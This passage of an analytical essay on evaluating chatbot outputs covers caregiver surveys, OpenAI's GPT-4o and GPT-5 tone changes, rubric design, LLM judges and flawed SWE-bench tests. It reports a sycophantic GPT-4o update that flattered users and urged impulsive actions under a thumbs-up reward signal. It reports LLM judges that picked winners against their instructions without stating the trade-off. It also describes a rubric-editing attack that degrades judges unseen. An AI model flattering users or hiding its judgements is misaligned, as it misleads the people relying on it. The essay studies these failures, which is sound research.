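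Commenters praised a warm, natural tone in 118 of the 443 positive comments. In 77 of the 415 negative comments, they complained that an answer was cold, and in 37 that it was too emotional. Eighteen caregivers rejected any empathy from an AI system. Some found it fake or patronising, some said it wasted time, and one doubted the information because no medical professional would talk that way.

Huang and colleagues call these reactions polarised, which is a little strong. Agreement about warmth was the lowest of the eight qualities, but an average of 0.38 means scores for a typical answer still clustered more than they split. It is also unclear whether the critics of warmth disliked these particular sentences or any expression of feeling from a machine. The researchers suggest testing this by not telling people whether a human or an AI system is replying.

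### "Too long" and "not enough detail"

Caregivers' most common complaint was that an answer was too long or slow to reach the point (120 comments), but almost as many comments (116) said that an answer lacked detail. These complaints conflict less than they seem to, because when the researchers read the second group closely, they found that people often wanted specific information rather than a longer answer. They wanted to know what to do next and when to see a doctor, where the information came from, or why the chatbot recommended something.

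"Lacks detail" is therefore a poor rubric criterion. A developer who took it literally would lengthen the answers and provoke more of the other complaint. "Says which symptoms mean the child needs a doctor" would be more useful, but caregivers often found the general complaint easier to write than the specific one. Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found that people caring for relatives with dementia were more satisfied with a model that gave specific, actionable advice than with a baseline model.

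The odds ratios fit this reading, since usefulness has the highest and comprehensiveness the lowest. The high odds ratio for thoroughness is also consistent with it, because a caregiver who wants a short answer can be satisfied with how much detail it gives. Comprehensiveness and thoroughness also overlap, so thoroughness may have absorbed some of the effect of comprehensiveness in the statistical model.

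Some caregivers proposed getting around the problem with a short first answer and the option of asking for more. The survey could not test this because people read fixed answers and could not reply.

### Disclaimers and the seriousness of the question

Whether people welcome disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, seems to depend on the situation. Caregivers often described them as responsible when an answer dealt with doses, treatments or serious symptoms. When an answer gave basic facts, people called the disclaimers redundant or patronising, and some said they reduced confidence in the advice.

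This finding rests on few comments, with 23 praising disclaimers and 18 objecting to them. Huang and colleagues did not control how urgent the questions were or test the same answers with and without disclaimers. The caregivers they quote in favour of disclaimers are also different people from those they quote against them. Two of the critics also objected to the chatbot's friendly tone, so they may prefer plain answers whatever the question.

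*But it sounded confident*, another 2026 study of medical advice, did vary the presence of disclaimers, along with the accuracy and tone of the advice. Disclaimers had mixed effects on people's willingness to seek a second opinion, depending on the symptoms in the scenario. This supports the idea that the situation matters, though wanting a second opinion is not the same as trusting an answer less. Accuracy had the strongest effect on trust. Tone had little effect on it, perhaps because participants tended to think the chatbot sounded confident even when the researchers had made it tentative.

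### Differences between people and between situations

A company needs to know whether a preference depends on the person or the situation. It can ask each customer once if some always want warmth and others never do. But if a customer wants warmth only when a refund is overdue, the company has to recognise that situation.

Suppose two customers, Ana and Ben, each rate a warm reply and a plain one. The table shows how many points higher each customer rates the warm reply. A negative number means the customer prefers the plain one.

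| What differs | Ana, overdue refund | Ana, routine enquiry | Ben, overdue refund | Ben, routine enquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the people | +2 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Only the situations | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| How each person reacts to the situation | +2 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

If a researcher asks Ana only about the overdue refund and Ben only about the routine enquiry, the first two rows give the same result, +2 and −1, so the researcher can't tell them apart. Comparisons between separate studies have the same weakness. In *Words are not enough*, Vafafar, Joel-Edgar and colleagues (2026) found that caregivers who used chatbots for emotional support wanted more empathy. They wanted the AI to listen actively, take account of their culture and religion, and make them feel heard. Many of the parents with questions about infections wanted the chatbot to get to the point. The difference in purpose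 could plausibly explain this, but the two studies also recruited different people.

Random assignment partly solves the problem. If researchers randomly give some people the overdue refund and others the routine enquiry, the two groups should have similar tastes, so a difference in their average preference must come from the situation. But averages can hide changes in individuals. In the last row of the table, the average preference for warmth is 0.5 points in both situations, although Ana and Ben each reverse their preference.

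To detect that, each person has to judge warm and plain replies in both situations. Repeating some of the pairs would also show how much of a reversal is only inconsistency. Adding more participants can't easily replace this design. In *Talk, Listen, Connect* (Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr, 2025), 2,586 people rated the empathy they felt for the tellers of personal stories, with about three people rating each story. The study's statistical model includes a separate level for each story but not for each reader. It can show that some stories evoke more empathy than others, but when two readers disagree about a story, it can't separate a lasting difference in temperament from inconsistency.

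The caregiver survey comes closer, because each person judged answers to three questions. Its model allows some caregivers to be more generous overall than others, but it assumes that satisfaction with warmth counts equally for every person and every question. Researchers could still sort the 40 questions by urgency and check whether satisfaction with warmth counts for less in the urgent ones. With only six ratings per person, they could learn little about individuals.

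The comments are inconclusive too. One caregiver said that in urgent situations they wanted to trust the advice, not hear the AI "sounding more like a friend at a kitchen table". The researchers present this as a preference that depends on context, but they also quote the same person among those who reject empathy from AI altogether.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies that run chatbots have data on the same people across many situations but publish little of it. Their accounts of product changes are still useful because they show which measures the companies relied on and what those measures missed.

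On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

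OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this addition and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

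OpenAI's automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these vague misgivings against the positive results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such misgivings even when A/B tests look good.

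The testers seem to be a good example of people who recognise a fault before they can name it. However, sycophancy was already a known criterion. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But the company's checks before release didn't include a test for it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, so their unease may not have been about flattery.

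The testers' misgivings may look more reliable in hindsight than they were. If testers find most updates slightly off, and users are happy with most of those updates, then this warning was right partly by luck. OpenAI would have to compare testers' impressions with later results over many releases, including successful ones, to judge how much weight such warnings deserve.

OpenAI said in its first post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs up records only a person's first reaction. Someone might enjoy the model's praise for one business plan, then trust the praise less after it has praised ten. One participant in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* described much the same experience.

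The posts don't show that this happened to many users, because the people who clicked thumbs up and the people who complained could have been different groups, with opposite tastes that didn't change.

### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

Four months later, users had the opposite complaint, that GPT-5 was too reserved and professional. It had become ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described its standard style as clear, neutral and adaptable. Users could instead choose one of four other personalities, including a warm "Listener" and an efficient, emotionless "Robot". OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, but on 12 August it restored the model for all paying users. Three days later, it made GPT-5 warmer in response to the complaint.

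The warmer version used small acknowledgements such as "Good question". OpenAI distinguished these from sycophancy, which it defined as excessive flattery that can feel insincere, and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported a backlash from some users. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer about to release a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" was appearing in answers that had not contained it before.

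OpenAI has kept adjusting the tone in both directions since then.

| Date | Change to the default tone |
|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes warmer |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 becomes warmer and more conversational |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant drops needless reassurance and disclaimers |

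The last change followed complaints that GPT-5.2 Instant could be overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions. For example, it began an answer about dating in San Francisco by telling the user that they were not broken. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says that problems of tone don't always show up in benchmarks.

If some users always want more warmth and others always want less, each of these changes will satisfy one group and annoy the other. A company that responds to the latest complaints could then go back and forth indefinitely, which could give the impression that users keep changing their minds even if no user's preference has changed.

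People who asked for GPT-4o in August did not necessarily want the flattery that others had rejected in April, because OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update long before GPT-5 arrived. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it recalled that some paying users had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and had also preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

### What complaints can show

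Public complaints are evidence that some people care about a quality, but poor evidence of how many do. A chatbot might have 1,000 users, of whom 100 want it to be warmer, 100 want it to be less warm and the rest don't mind. If 20 of those who want more warmth complain and 2 of those who want less do, the company will receive ten times as many requests for more warmth as for less, although the two groups are the same size.

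Usage figures have the opposite problem. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users revolted, partly because they found the newer model cold by comparison. The small percentage doesn't show that few people wanted warmth, because GPT-4o was not the default and people who wanted a friendlier style could by then choose one for the newer models. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is also several hundred thousand people.

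Complaints also come from people who know which model they are using. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) noted that users had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and rebelled when it changed. Some might have objected to any unfamiliar style, including a warmer one. A blind comparison, like those on Chatbot Arena, would reduce the influence of this attachment.

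Complaints can still reveal criteria that an earlier survey would miss. Caregivers rated warmth as the least important quality before they saw any answers, and ChatGPT users might have done the same before GPT-5. People may not think of a quality they take for granted until it disappears. The complaints fit this explanation, but nobody asked these users for their criteria beforehand.

### Speed and thoroughness

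People also differ in how long they will wait for an answer. In September 2025, after some users complained that GPT-5's reasoning version was slow, OpenAI let paying users choose how long it thought before answering. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened two of the settings in January 2026 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake and restored it in February.

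People who generally prefer speed don't always want it. The same user may want a quick conversion from miles to kilometres but be happy to wait several minutes for a check of a contract. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes an attempt to serve both needs automatically. The reasoning version of GPT-5.1 was roughly twice as fast as its predecessor on the fastest tasks and twice as slow on the slowest.

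Records of how people use the thinking-time setting would help separate differences between people from differences between tasks. If most users choose one setting and keep it, the differences are mainly between people. If the same users repeatedly switch to longer thinking for difficult questions and back for easy ones, the task matters. But the setting stays in place until the user changes it, so some people might keep it out of habit.

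### Whether empathy and efficiency have to conflict

One could object that warmth and efficiency don't really conflict. Perhaps people only dislike bad writing, and a good answer would be both warm and efficient. Refund replies A and B seemed to offer either warmth or a date, but a company could write: "I'm sorry your refund is late. It will arrive on 14 March." This reply is short, polite and informative, and most judges would probably prefer it to both A and B.

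Much of the caregiver survey supports the objection. Respondents most often praised answers for getting straight to the point and for having a warm, natural tone. Complaints about length outnumbered complaints about excessive empathy by more than three to one, and people mostly objected to surplus information. However, the experiment did not test tone on its own. The four styles also differed in length and density of information, so an empathetic answer could have lost support because it was longer.

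Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) argue that strong emotional language can make someone more resistant if it doesn't match what they need. Their method, *EMPA*, tests how well models support people over a whole conversation and scores the direction of the support separately from its strength. Language models simulate the users, with needs that the researchers specified, so the method can't establish how real people would react. But the work suggests that some apparent conflicts between empathy and efficiency come from the wrong kind of empathy rather than too much of it.

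Better writing can't remove every conflict. Even one well-chosen sentence of sympathy may make an answer less credible to the caregivers who distrust any sympathy from a machine, while others will find the answer cold without it. Speed and thoroughness also conflict when a model needs more time to check its work. Warmth can conflict with honesty if the user wants approval for a bad plan, although a model can disagree politely. OpenAI calls warmth without sycophancy an ongoing research challenge.

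An experiment could measure how much conflict remains between empathy and efficiency. Researchers would write four versions of each answer: short and warm, short and plain, long and warm, and long and plain. All four would contain the same essential facts and next steps. Every participant would judge all four versions for several urgent and several routine questions. If nearly everyone preferred the short, warm version for both kinds of question, the conflict would have come mostly from poor writing. If participants consistently preferred different versions from one another, or their preferences changed between urgent and routine questions, no single style would suit every person and question.

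OpenAI's main response has been to let users choose. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called customisation the real solution in a post quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025). ChatGPT now offers styles such as "Friendly" and "Efficient", and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These suit people with steady tastes, but OpenAI says that preferences vary "from person to person and even from conversation to conversation", and a chosen style applies to all of a user's chats. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day and a brisk answer about a fever has to change the setting each time or tell the model what they want in that conversation.

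## What fixed rubrics, metrics and benchmarks leave undecided

A benchmark's criteria have to stay the same for scores from different months to be comparable, even though ChatGPT's tone can change from month to month. Fixing the criteria also prevents criteria drift, in which people change their criteria as they grade. However, a fixed list may not determine which of two outputs is better, and the higher-scoring output may not be the more useful one.

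### Criteria written by physicians

Health advice is one of the best cases for fixed criteria. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, an average of about 185 each. The criteria are specific to each conversation, so a question about a feverish baby could have the criterion "asks how old the baby is". Each criterion is a yes-or-no statement, and an answer's score depends on which ones it meets.

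A physician only has to think about one conversation at a time, which partly answers Sadler's objection that no list can cover every quality that might matter in an essay. Physicians also bring knowledge that isn't in the question, as did the dietitians who set limits on sugar before they saw any answers.

But *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether an answer met a criterion. This figure covers 34 "consensus criteria", so the rate may differ for the thousands of others. HealthBench's developers blamed disagreement on ambiguous criteria and conversations, and on differences in physicians' specialism, risk tolerance and communication style.

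The strength of this agreement depends on how often answers meet the criteria. If two physicians judge each case and each says "met" half the time, 77.5% agreement gives a kappa of 0.55. If each says "met" 80% of the time, chance alone would produce 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.30. Either way, the disagreement limits how well an LLM judge can do, because the judge can match only one of two physicians who give opposite verdicts.

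### Three faults in a rubric

Some faults would remain even if everyone scored every criterion the same way. Suppose a company's rubric for refund replies has three criteria: the reply gives a refund date, apologises, and uses at most 60 words.

| Fault | Example | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | No criterion requires the date to be correct | A bad reply passes everything |
| Missing weights | One reply gives a date but no apology, and another apologises but gives no date | People agree on every criterion but not on which reply is better |
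| Wrong criterion | The customer needs instructions that take 100 words | A good reply fails |

The company can find missing weights by reading the rubric and working out which combinations of passes and failures have no clear winner. Missing and wrong criteria are harder to spot in advance. The company may not realise that the word limit is a mistake until someone writes a good reply of 100 words.

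### When the weights are missing

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rubric that doesn't say how much each criterion counts. The question is how to get to a university campus. Answer A suggests walking, which is free, or taking the bus, which is faster for longer trips. Answer B recommends a single option in a few words. The table shows which criteria each answer meets and two sets of weights that the rubric permits.

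| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Answer A beats answer B by 0.70 to 0.30 under one weighting of the rubric's criteria and loses by the same margin under another. The rubric therefore gives no reason to prefer either answer, even if everyone agrees on which criteria each one passes or fails.

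Pan and colleagues propose that a rubric supports a verdict only if every weighting it permits favours the same answer. To check this, write x₁ to x_K for A's score minus B's on each criterion, and calculate

gap = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_K x_K

for all the permitted weights. A wins if even the smallest gap is above zero, and B wins if even the largest is below zero. Otherwise there is no supported winner. In the campus example, the gap runs from −0.4 to 0.4.

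The same rule applies to the original refund replies. A scored 8 for empathy and 4 for efficiency, and B scored 3 and 9. If empathy has weight w and efficiency has weight 1 − w, A's weighted score minus B's is 10w − 5. If the company decides only that w is between 0.4 and 0.6, the difference runs from −1 to 1 and neither reply wins. If it decides that w is between 0.55 and 0.7, the difference runs from 0.5 to 2 and A wins. A manager who can't state an exact weight may still be able to give a range narrow enough to determine the winner. Narrowing the range further can decide more pairs, but it never reverses a result that held across the wider range.

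A rubric may also require every criterion to count for something without giving any weights. One answer then beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, which is the strict Pareto rule. This rule finds no winner between a long correct answer and a short wrong one, even though most people would pick the correct one. A company that wants correctness to come first can easily say so in the rubric, but people would be much less likely to agree on how to weigh an apology against a date.

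### Judges that pick a winner anyway

LLM judges often pick a winner when the rubric doesn't support one. To test this, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as adding numbers or converting units. Each answer passes or fails each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In 1,345 pairs, each answer passes at least one criterion that the other fails.

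The researchers first told the judge which answer had won each criterion, or that the two had tied, so it didn't need to read the answers. They also gave it the strict Pareto rule and told it not to invent weights or count which answer had won more criteria. Six openly available models, all running without a reasoning step, correctly judged every pair that had no conflict. But they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts.

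The researchers then swapped the labels A and B. GLM-4-9B, the model with the 81% rate, picked the same label both times in 766 conflicts, so it was choosing a position rather than an answer. Together, the six models chose the same answer in both orders 577 times, and every time it was the answer that had won more criteria, although the instructions had ruled this out.

Reasoning largely fixed the problem. In a related test, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements.

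Following a stated rule is easier than recognising that a rubric lacks one. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model, received the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. When the instructions included the strict rule, it never picked an unsupported winner. When the instructions left the trade-off open, it picked a winner 176 times out of 400. In 119 of the 400 cases (29.8%), it did not state the trade-off it had made. The output format also changed between the two versions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

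A company can send only one reply, so someone has to decide whether the date or the apology matters more. The problem arises when the judge doesn't state the trade-off, because the company then doesn't find out that the judge has decided on its behalf. The researchers chose the pairs to contain conflicts, so 29.8% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

### The same criteria scored by other people

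Stating the weights would not settle whose scores to use. Pan and colleagues examined this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose the better one overall. When the researchers applied the strict Pareto rule to one person's verdicts on the three criteria, the result conflicted with that person's overall choice in only 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). When they used the average of the other three people's verdicts instead, the result conflicted with that choice in 780 comparisons (28.8%).

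Substituting a single other person's verdicts had much the same effect, so averaging did not cause the rise. Missing weights can't explain it either, since the comparisons included only pairs in which one answer won under the strict rule both times. People may have understood "helpful" in different ways, like the annotators Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

The 0.6% figure probably makes people's judgements look more orderly than they are, because an overall preference can influence the verdicts on all three criteria. Momentary errors may also contribute to the gap. If a person misreads an answer, the mistake will affect their overall choice and their own verdicts on the criteria, but not anyone else's verdicts. Some of the 28.8% could therefore reflect such errors rather than lasting differences between people.

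LLM judges can also read the criteria differently from people. The researchers selected 23 pairs of answers for which all four people agreed on how the answers compared on each criterion, and judged each answer better on at least one. The strict rule allows no winner when the criteria conflict in this way, but GPT-6.1 Sol still picked one in 16 of 45 usable judgements. It had applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which showed no conflict.

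### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Weighting criteria doesn't help if the list omits an important quality. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for long research reports whose developers spent more than 2,800 hours on about 2,600 criteria. Of these, 39.4% covered things that users expect but don't ask for. A developer who took criteria only from the wording of each request would have missed them.

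The survey notes that an explicit rubric can also draw judges' attention away from qualities it doesn't list. It reports that rubrics make judges more accurate on ordinary examples but less accurate on adversarial ones, which are designed to mislead them. An answer that meets every listed criterion but has a serious fault elsewhere would be especially likely to get past a judge using a rubric.

Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that for any finite list of criteria, there is some true measure of quality that the list does not predict at all. Suppose a company scores refund replies for empathy and length, but customers care only about whether the date is right. If correct dates are equally common among all combinations of empathy and length, no weighting of the two scores will predict what customers think.

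The proof shows that such a case always exists, but not that it is common, so it doesn't justify the survey's conclusion that fixed rubrics are mathematically guaranteed to fail across tasks. A rubric for refund replies, for example, only needs to work for those replies. The proof also applies to criteria written separately for each task, since they too form a finite list.

### Rubrics written by language models

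Expert time is expensive, so developers often have a language model write the rubric. The survey describes RubricBench, a test of 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. Judges' accuracy rose by an average of 27% when the researchers replaced model-written rubrics with human ones. The model-written rubrics focused on surface features such as format and length, and often left out safety or whether the task was feasible.

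A poor rubric can be worse than none. In another study in the survey, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging answers fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% when it used one that a model had generated naively. But the survey also cites health research in which repeatedly refined model-written rubrics ranked answers about as consistently as physicians did, at a thousandth of the cost.

If models share an understanding of quality, a rubric written by one should work for another. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with GER-Eval, in which five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote rubrics for four kinds of text. The rubrics typically had five to eight criteria, most of which matched criteria people had written for the same task. All five models then scored the same outputs using a rubric from GPT-4o or Llama. The table gives the range of intraclass correlations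 across the criteria in each rubric, where 1 means the models' scores agreed perfectly.

| Author of the rubric | Dialogue | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.02 to 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 to 0.78 | 0.00 to 0.19 |

The models' scores agreed fairly well for dialogue, though less on some of GPT-4o's criteria, such as creativity. They barely agreed for biomedical summaries, even on accuracy. Agreement can also be low when the summaries differ little in quality, but the models had the same difficulty with human-written rubrics. With those rubrics, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 to 0.82 for dialogue, but only −0.09 to 0.30 for biomedical summaries. The models probably lacked the knowledge to judge the summaries, whoever wrote the criteria.

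The rubric survey by Chen and colleagues cites this study as evidence against writing a rubric once and using it with every model. The dialogue results don't support such a general conclusion. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may agree more about biomedical text.

A rubric's wording can matter even when its criteria stay essentially the same. The survey describes an attack in which natural-looking edits to a rubric reduced a judge's accuracy in a chosen subject by up to 27.9%. The edits barely changed benchmark results, so a developer who checked only the benchmark would have had no reason to suspect them.

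### Metrics without a stated criterion

Many researchers score text with an automatic metric, a formula that turns an output into a number. One of the most common, BLEU, counts the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Suppose the reference is "Your money will arrive on 14 March". The reply "Your money will arrive on 24 March" shares six of its seven words with the reference, while "Expect the refund by 14 March" shares only two of its six. BLEU would give the first reply a higher score, even though it gets the date wrong.

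*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract evaluation methods from conference papers published between 2020 and 2025. It analysed 3,334 papers on text generation, about 95% of which used automatic metrics. Annotators read 50 papers to find out what the metrics were supposed to measure. Only 21–36% of metric mentions stated a criterion for the metric, and only 6% of the papers stated one for every metric they used.

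When papers named criteria for human or LLM judges, the criteria depended on the task. Dialogue researchers who used human judges most often asked about coherence, and were much more likely than other researchers to ask how engaging or appropriate a reply was. Researchers working on question answering mostly asked whether the answer was correct. Over time, those working on summaries paid more attention to omissions and factual accuracy, and less to fluency.

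If nearly all recent models write fluently, a fluency score no longer helps to tell them apart. That could explain the decline of fluency as a criterion even if researchers value it as much as before. Similarly, a company could drop "uses correct spelling" from its refund rubric because nearly every reply meets it, and still reject any reply full of mistakes.

The share of papers using LLM judges grew from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Yang and colleagues report that 254 of the 679 papers with an LLM judge (37%) compared it with people, which is fewer than 8% of all the papers they covered. In a sample of these comparisons, LLM judges matched people moderately well on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. A judge that agrees with people about which answer is better may therefore still be poor at identifying what is wrong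 with the worse one.

### Quality scores and sales

A rubric can contain sensible criteria that everyone applies the same way and still reward the wrong things. Detecting this requires a result from outside the rubric. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used sales on a Chinese matchmaking platform as that result. Consultants on the platform sell a premium service to parents seeking partners for their adult children.

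The researchers selected 60 chats between parents and human consultants, 25 of which had led to a payment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each chat from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The table shows the weight of each quality in the rubric and how strongly its score correlated with payment.

| Quality | Weight | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 20% | 0.37 |
| Pacing | 20% | 0.35 |
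| Empathy | 20% | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 10% | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 15% | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 5% | 0.14 |
| Memory of the conversation | 10% | 0.02 |
| Combined score | | 0.27 |

Only the first two qualities correlated significantly with payment after correction for multiple tests. The combined score correlated less strongly than either, which the researchers attribute to dilution by qualities that don't predict sales. Raising the weight of pacing to 40% and removing memory, as an earlier pilot had suggested, increased the combined correlation to 0.35. But the researchers did not test whether the combined score was a significantly weaker predictor than those two qualities, and in a sample of 60 the difference could easily be chance. The sample is also too small to show, as they claim, that memory is irrelevant to sales.

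The pilot shows that a small check can mislead. It covered 14 chats, some with an AI system and some with human consultants, and the researchers had chosen most of the human chats because they had ended in a sale. The AI system had higher quality scores on average but made no sales, so higher scores seemed to go with fewer sales. Among human consultants in the larger sample, higher scores went with more sales.

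Even a reliable correlation would not show that a quality causes sales. A parent who already intends to pay may talk more openly about what she wants, which would raise the consultant's score for finding out her needs. The judge may also have scored pacing higher in chats where the parent was clearly ready to buy.

Sales are also only one measure of a good conversation. A parent may pay because the consultant understood her or because he skilfully pressured her, and a rubric weighted to predict payment could reward both. Sales data can show which criteria predict payment, but the platform still has to decide how much to value treating parents well when that doesn't increase sales.

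### Tests that rejected correct code

Computer code might seem to avoid these problems, because a program either works or it doesn't. In SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, models try to fix real faults in 12 open-source Python projects. Each fix has to pass a set of tests the model can't see, which check that the fault is gone and that the change hasn't broken anything else.

Some of the original SWE-bench tests rejected correct fixes, and many task descriptions were vague. In 2024, OpenAI therefore worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems. Three engineers checked each one, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

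In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that the benchmark still had serious faults. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A test can be too narrow, accepting only one of several correct solutions, or too wide, checking for something not specified in the task.

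Useful Machines' *SWE-bench Verified benchmark ceiling*, a blog post about the audit, describes the same 59.4% as including faults in the problem descriptions. These are hard to separate from faults in the tests, because a vague description allows several reasonable solutions and a test based on only one of them will reject the rest.

The figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to be faulty. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. That is still enough to distort a comparison between models that solve most of the sound problems.

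The faulty tests may also favour models that have memorised the original human fixes, because tests written around those fixes reject other correct solutions. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fixes, which suggests that they had seen them in training.

The engineers who reviewed the problems in 2024 were looking for unfair tests, so their criteria don't explain what they missed. They may have missed the faults because it is hard to see that a test rejects a correct solution until somebody writes that solution. By 2026, reviewers knew which problems to check because o3 had repeatedly failed them.

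OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and found serious problems in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

### Where fixed criteria work well

In many comparisons, one output is better on every criterion that separates the two, so the weights don't matter. Pan and colleagues analyzed 30,425 comparisons in HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared models on four criteria, such as task performance and safety, and also chose an overall winner. The strict Pareto rule produced a winner in 78.0% of the comparisons. Where the person had also chosen a winner, the rule's winner differed from theirs only 0.87% of the time. As with MultiPref, the same people judged the criteria and the overall winner, so the agreement between the rule and their overall choices may be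 somewhat inflated.

A rough range of weights can settle some of the remaining cases. Suppose each of the four criteria must have a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, and A wins on three of them while B wins on safety. Even if safety has its maximum weight of 0.4, the other three add up to 0.6, so A wins. If the company lets safety count for up to 0.55, the other three could add up to only 0.45, so the range no longer settles which one wins.

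With weights in the range of 0.2 to 0.4, the researchers could decide another 756 comparisons. These verdicts differed from people's overall choices 3.9% of the time, more than four times as often as verdicts under the strict rule. In a separate test on MultiPref, the researchers inferred each person's range of weights from up to four of their earlier choices. This allowed 106 extra verdicts, 16 of which contradicted the person's own choice. Inferring someone's weights from a few choices is therefore risky.

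Fixed criteria also work well as minimum requirements. A company that rejects every reply with the wrong refund date never has to weigh the date against the tone. Two people who check the date against the customer's order should get the same result. These requirements identify the acceptable replies but not the best one.

Larger tasks can also sometimes be divided into narrow checks. The rubric survey by Chen and colleagues describes PaperBench, which tests whether models can reproduce machine-learning research. Its developers worked with the researchers who wrote the original papers to divide the task into 8,316 separately scored items, so a model gets credit for partial success. Those researchers know what a successful reproduction involves, and that is easier to specify than what makes research good.

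A company can also use a rubric to decide which outputs people should read. In the HUMAINE data, Pan and colleagues picked whichever side had won more criteria, then set aside the 8.3% of verdicts that would change or become a tie under some weighting between 0.2 and 0.4. These included 263 of the 487 verdicts that contradicted people's overall choices. A company could have its staff read such pairs and leave the rest to the rubric, but the staff would first have to agree on how to settle the trade-offs.

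## Tests of methods that let criteria change

A company will eventually have to revise a rubric that leaves a trade-off open or rewards the wrong thing. Several research teams have built methods for working out and revising criteria during evaluation. Some help people rewrite a rubric while they look at outputs. Others change the criteria or the data that developers use to train a model. The training methods have had larger tests, but none of those tests involved people whose standards were changing.

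### EvaluLLM and EvalAssist

In EvaluLLM, a prototype from IBM, the user enters a prompt, picks several models to answer it, and describes a good answer in a free text box. An LLM judge then compares the answers in pairs and ranks the models by how often their answers win. Finally, the user picks the best answers with the models' names hidden, and the tool reports how often the judge agrees with the user.

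Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, watched eight practitioners use EvaluLLM to find the best model for writing news headlines. One participant struggled because the tool asked for criteria before it showed him any outputs. Another said it was hard to express criteria in a way the LLM judge would understand, and that it could also be hard to work out what makes a headline good.

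Participants also tended to start with accuracy and turn to style later, because clients mainly want correct answers at the start of a project. A team that adds a criterion about tone to its rubric in the third month may have planned to leave tone until later, rather than changed its mind.

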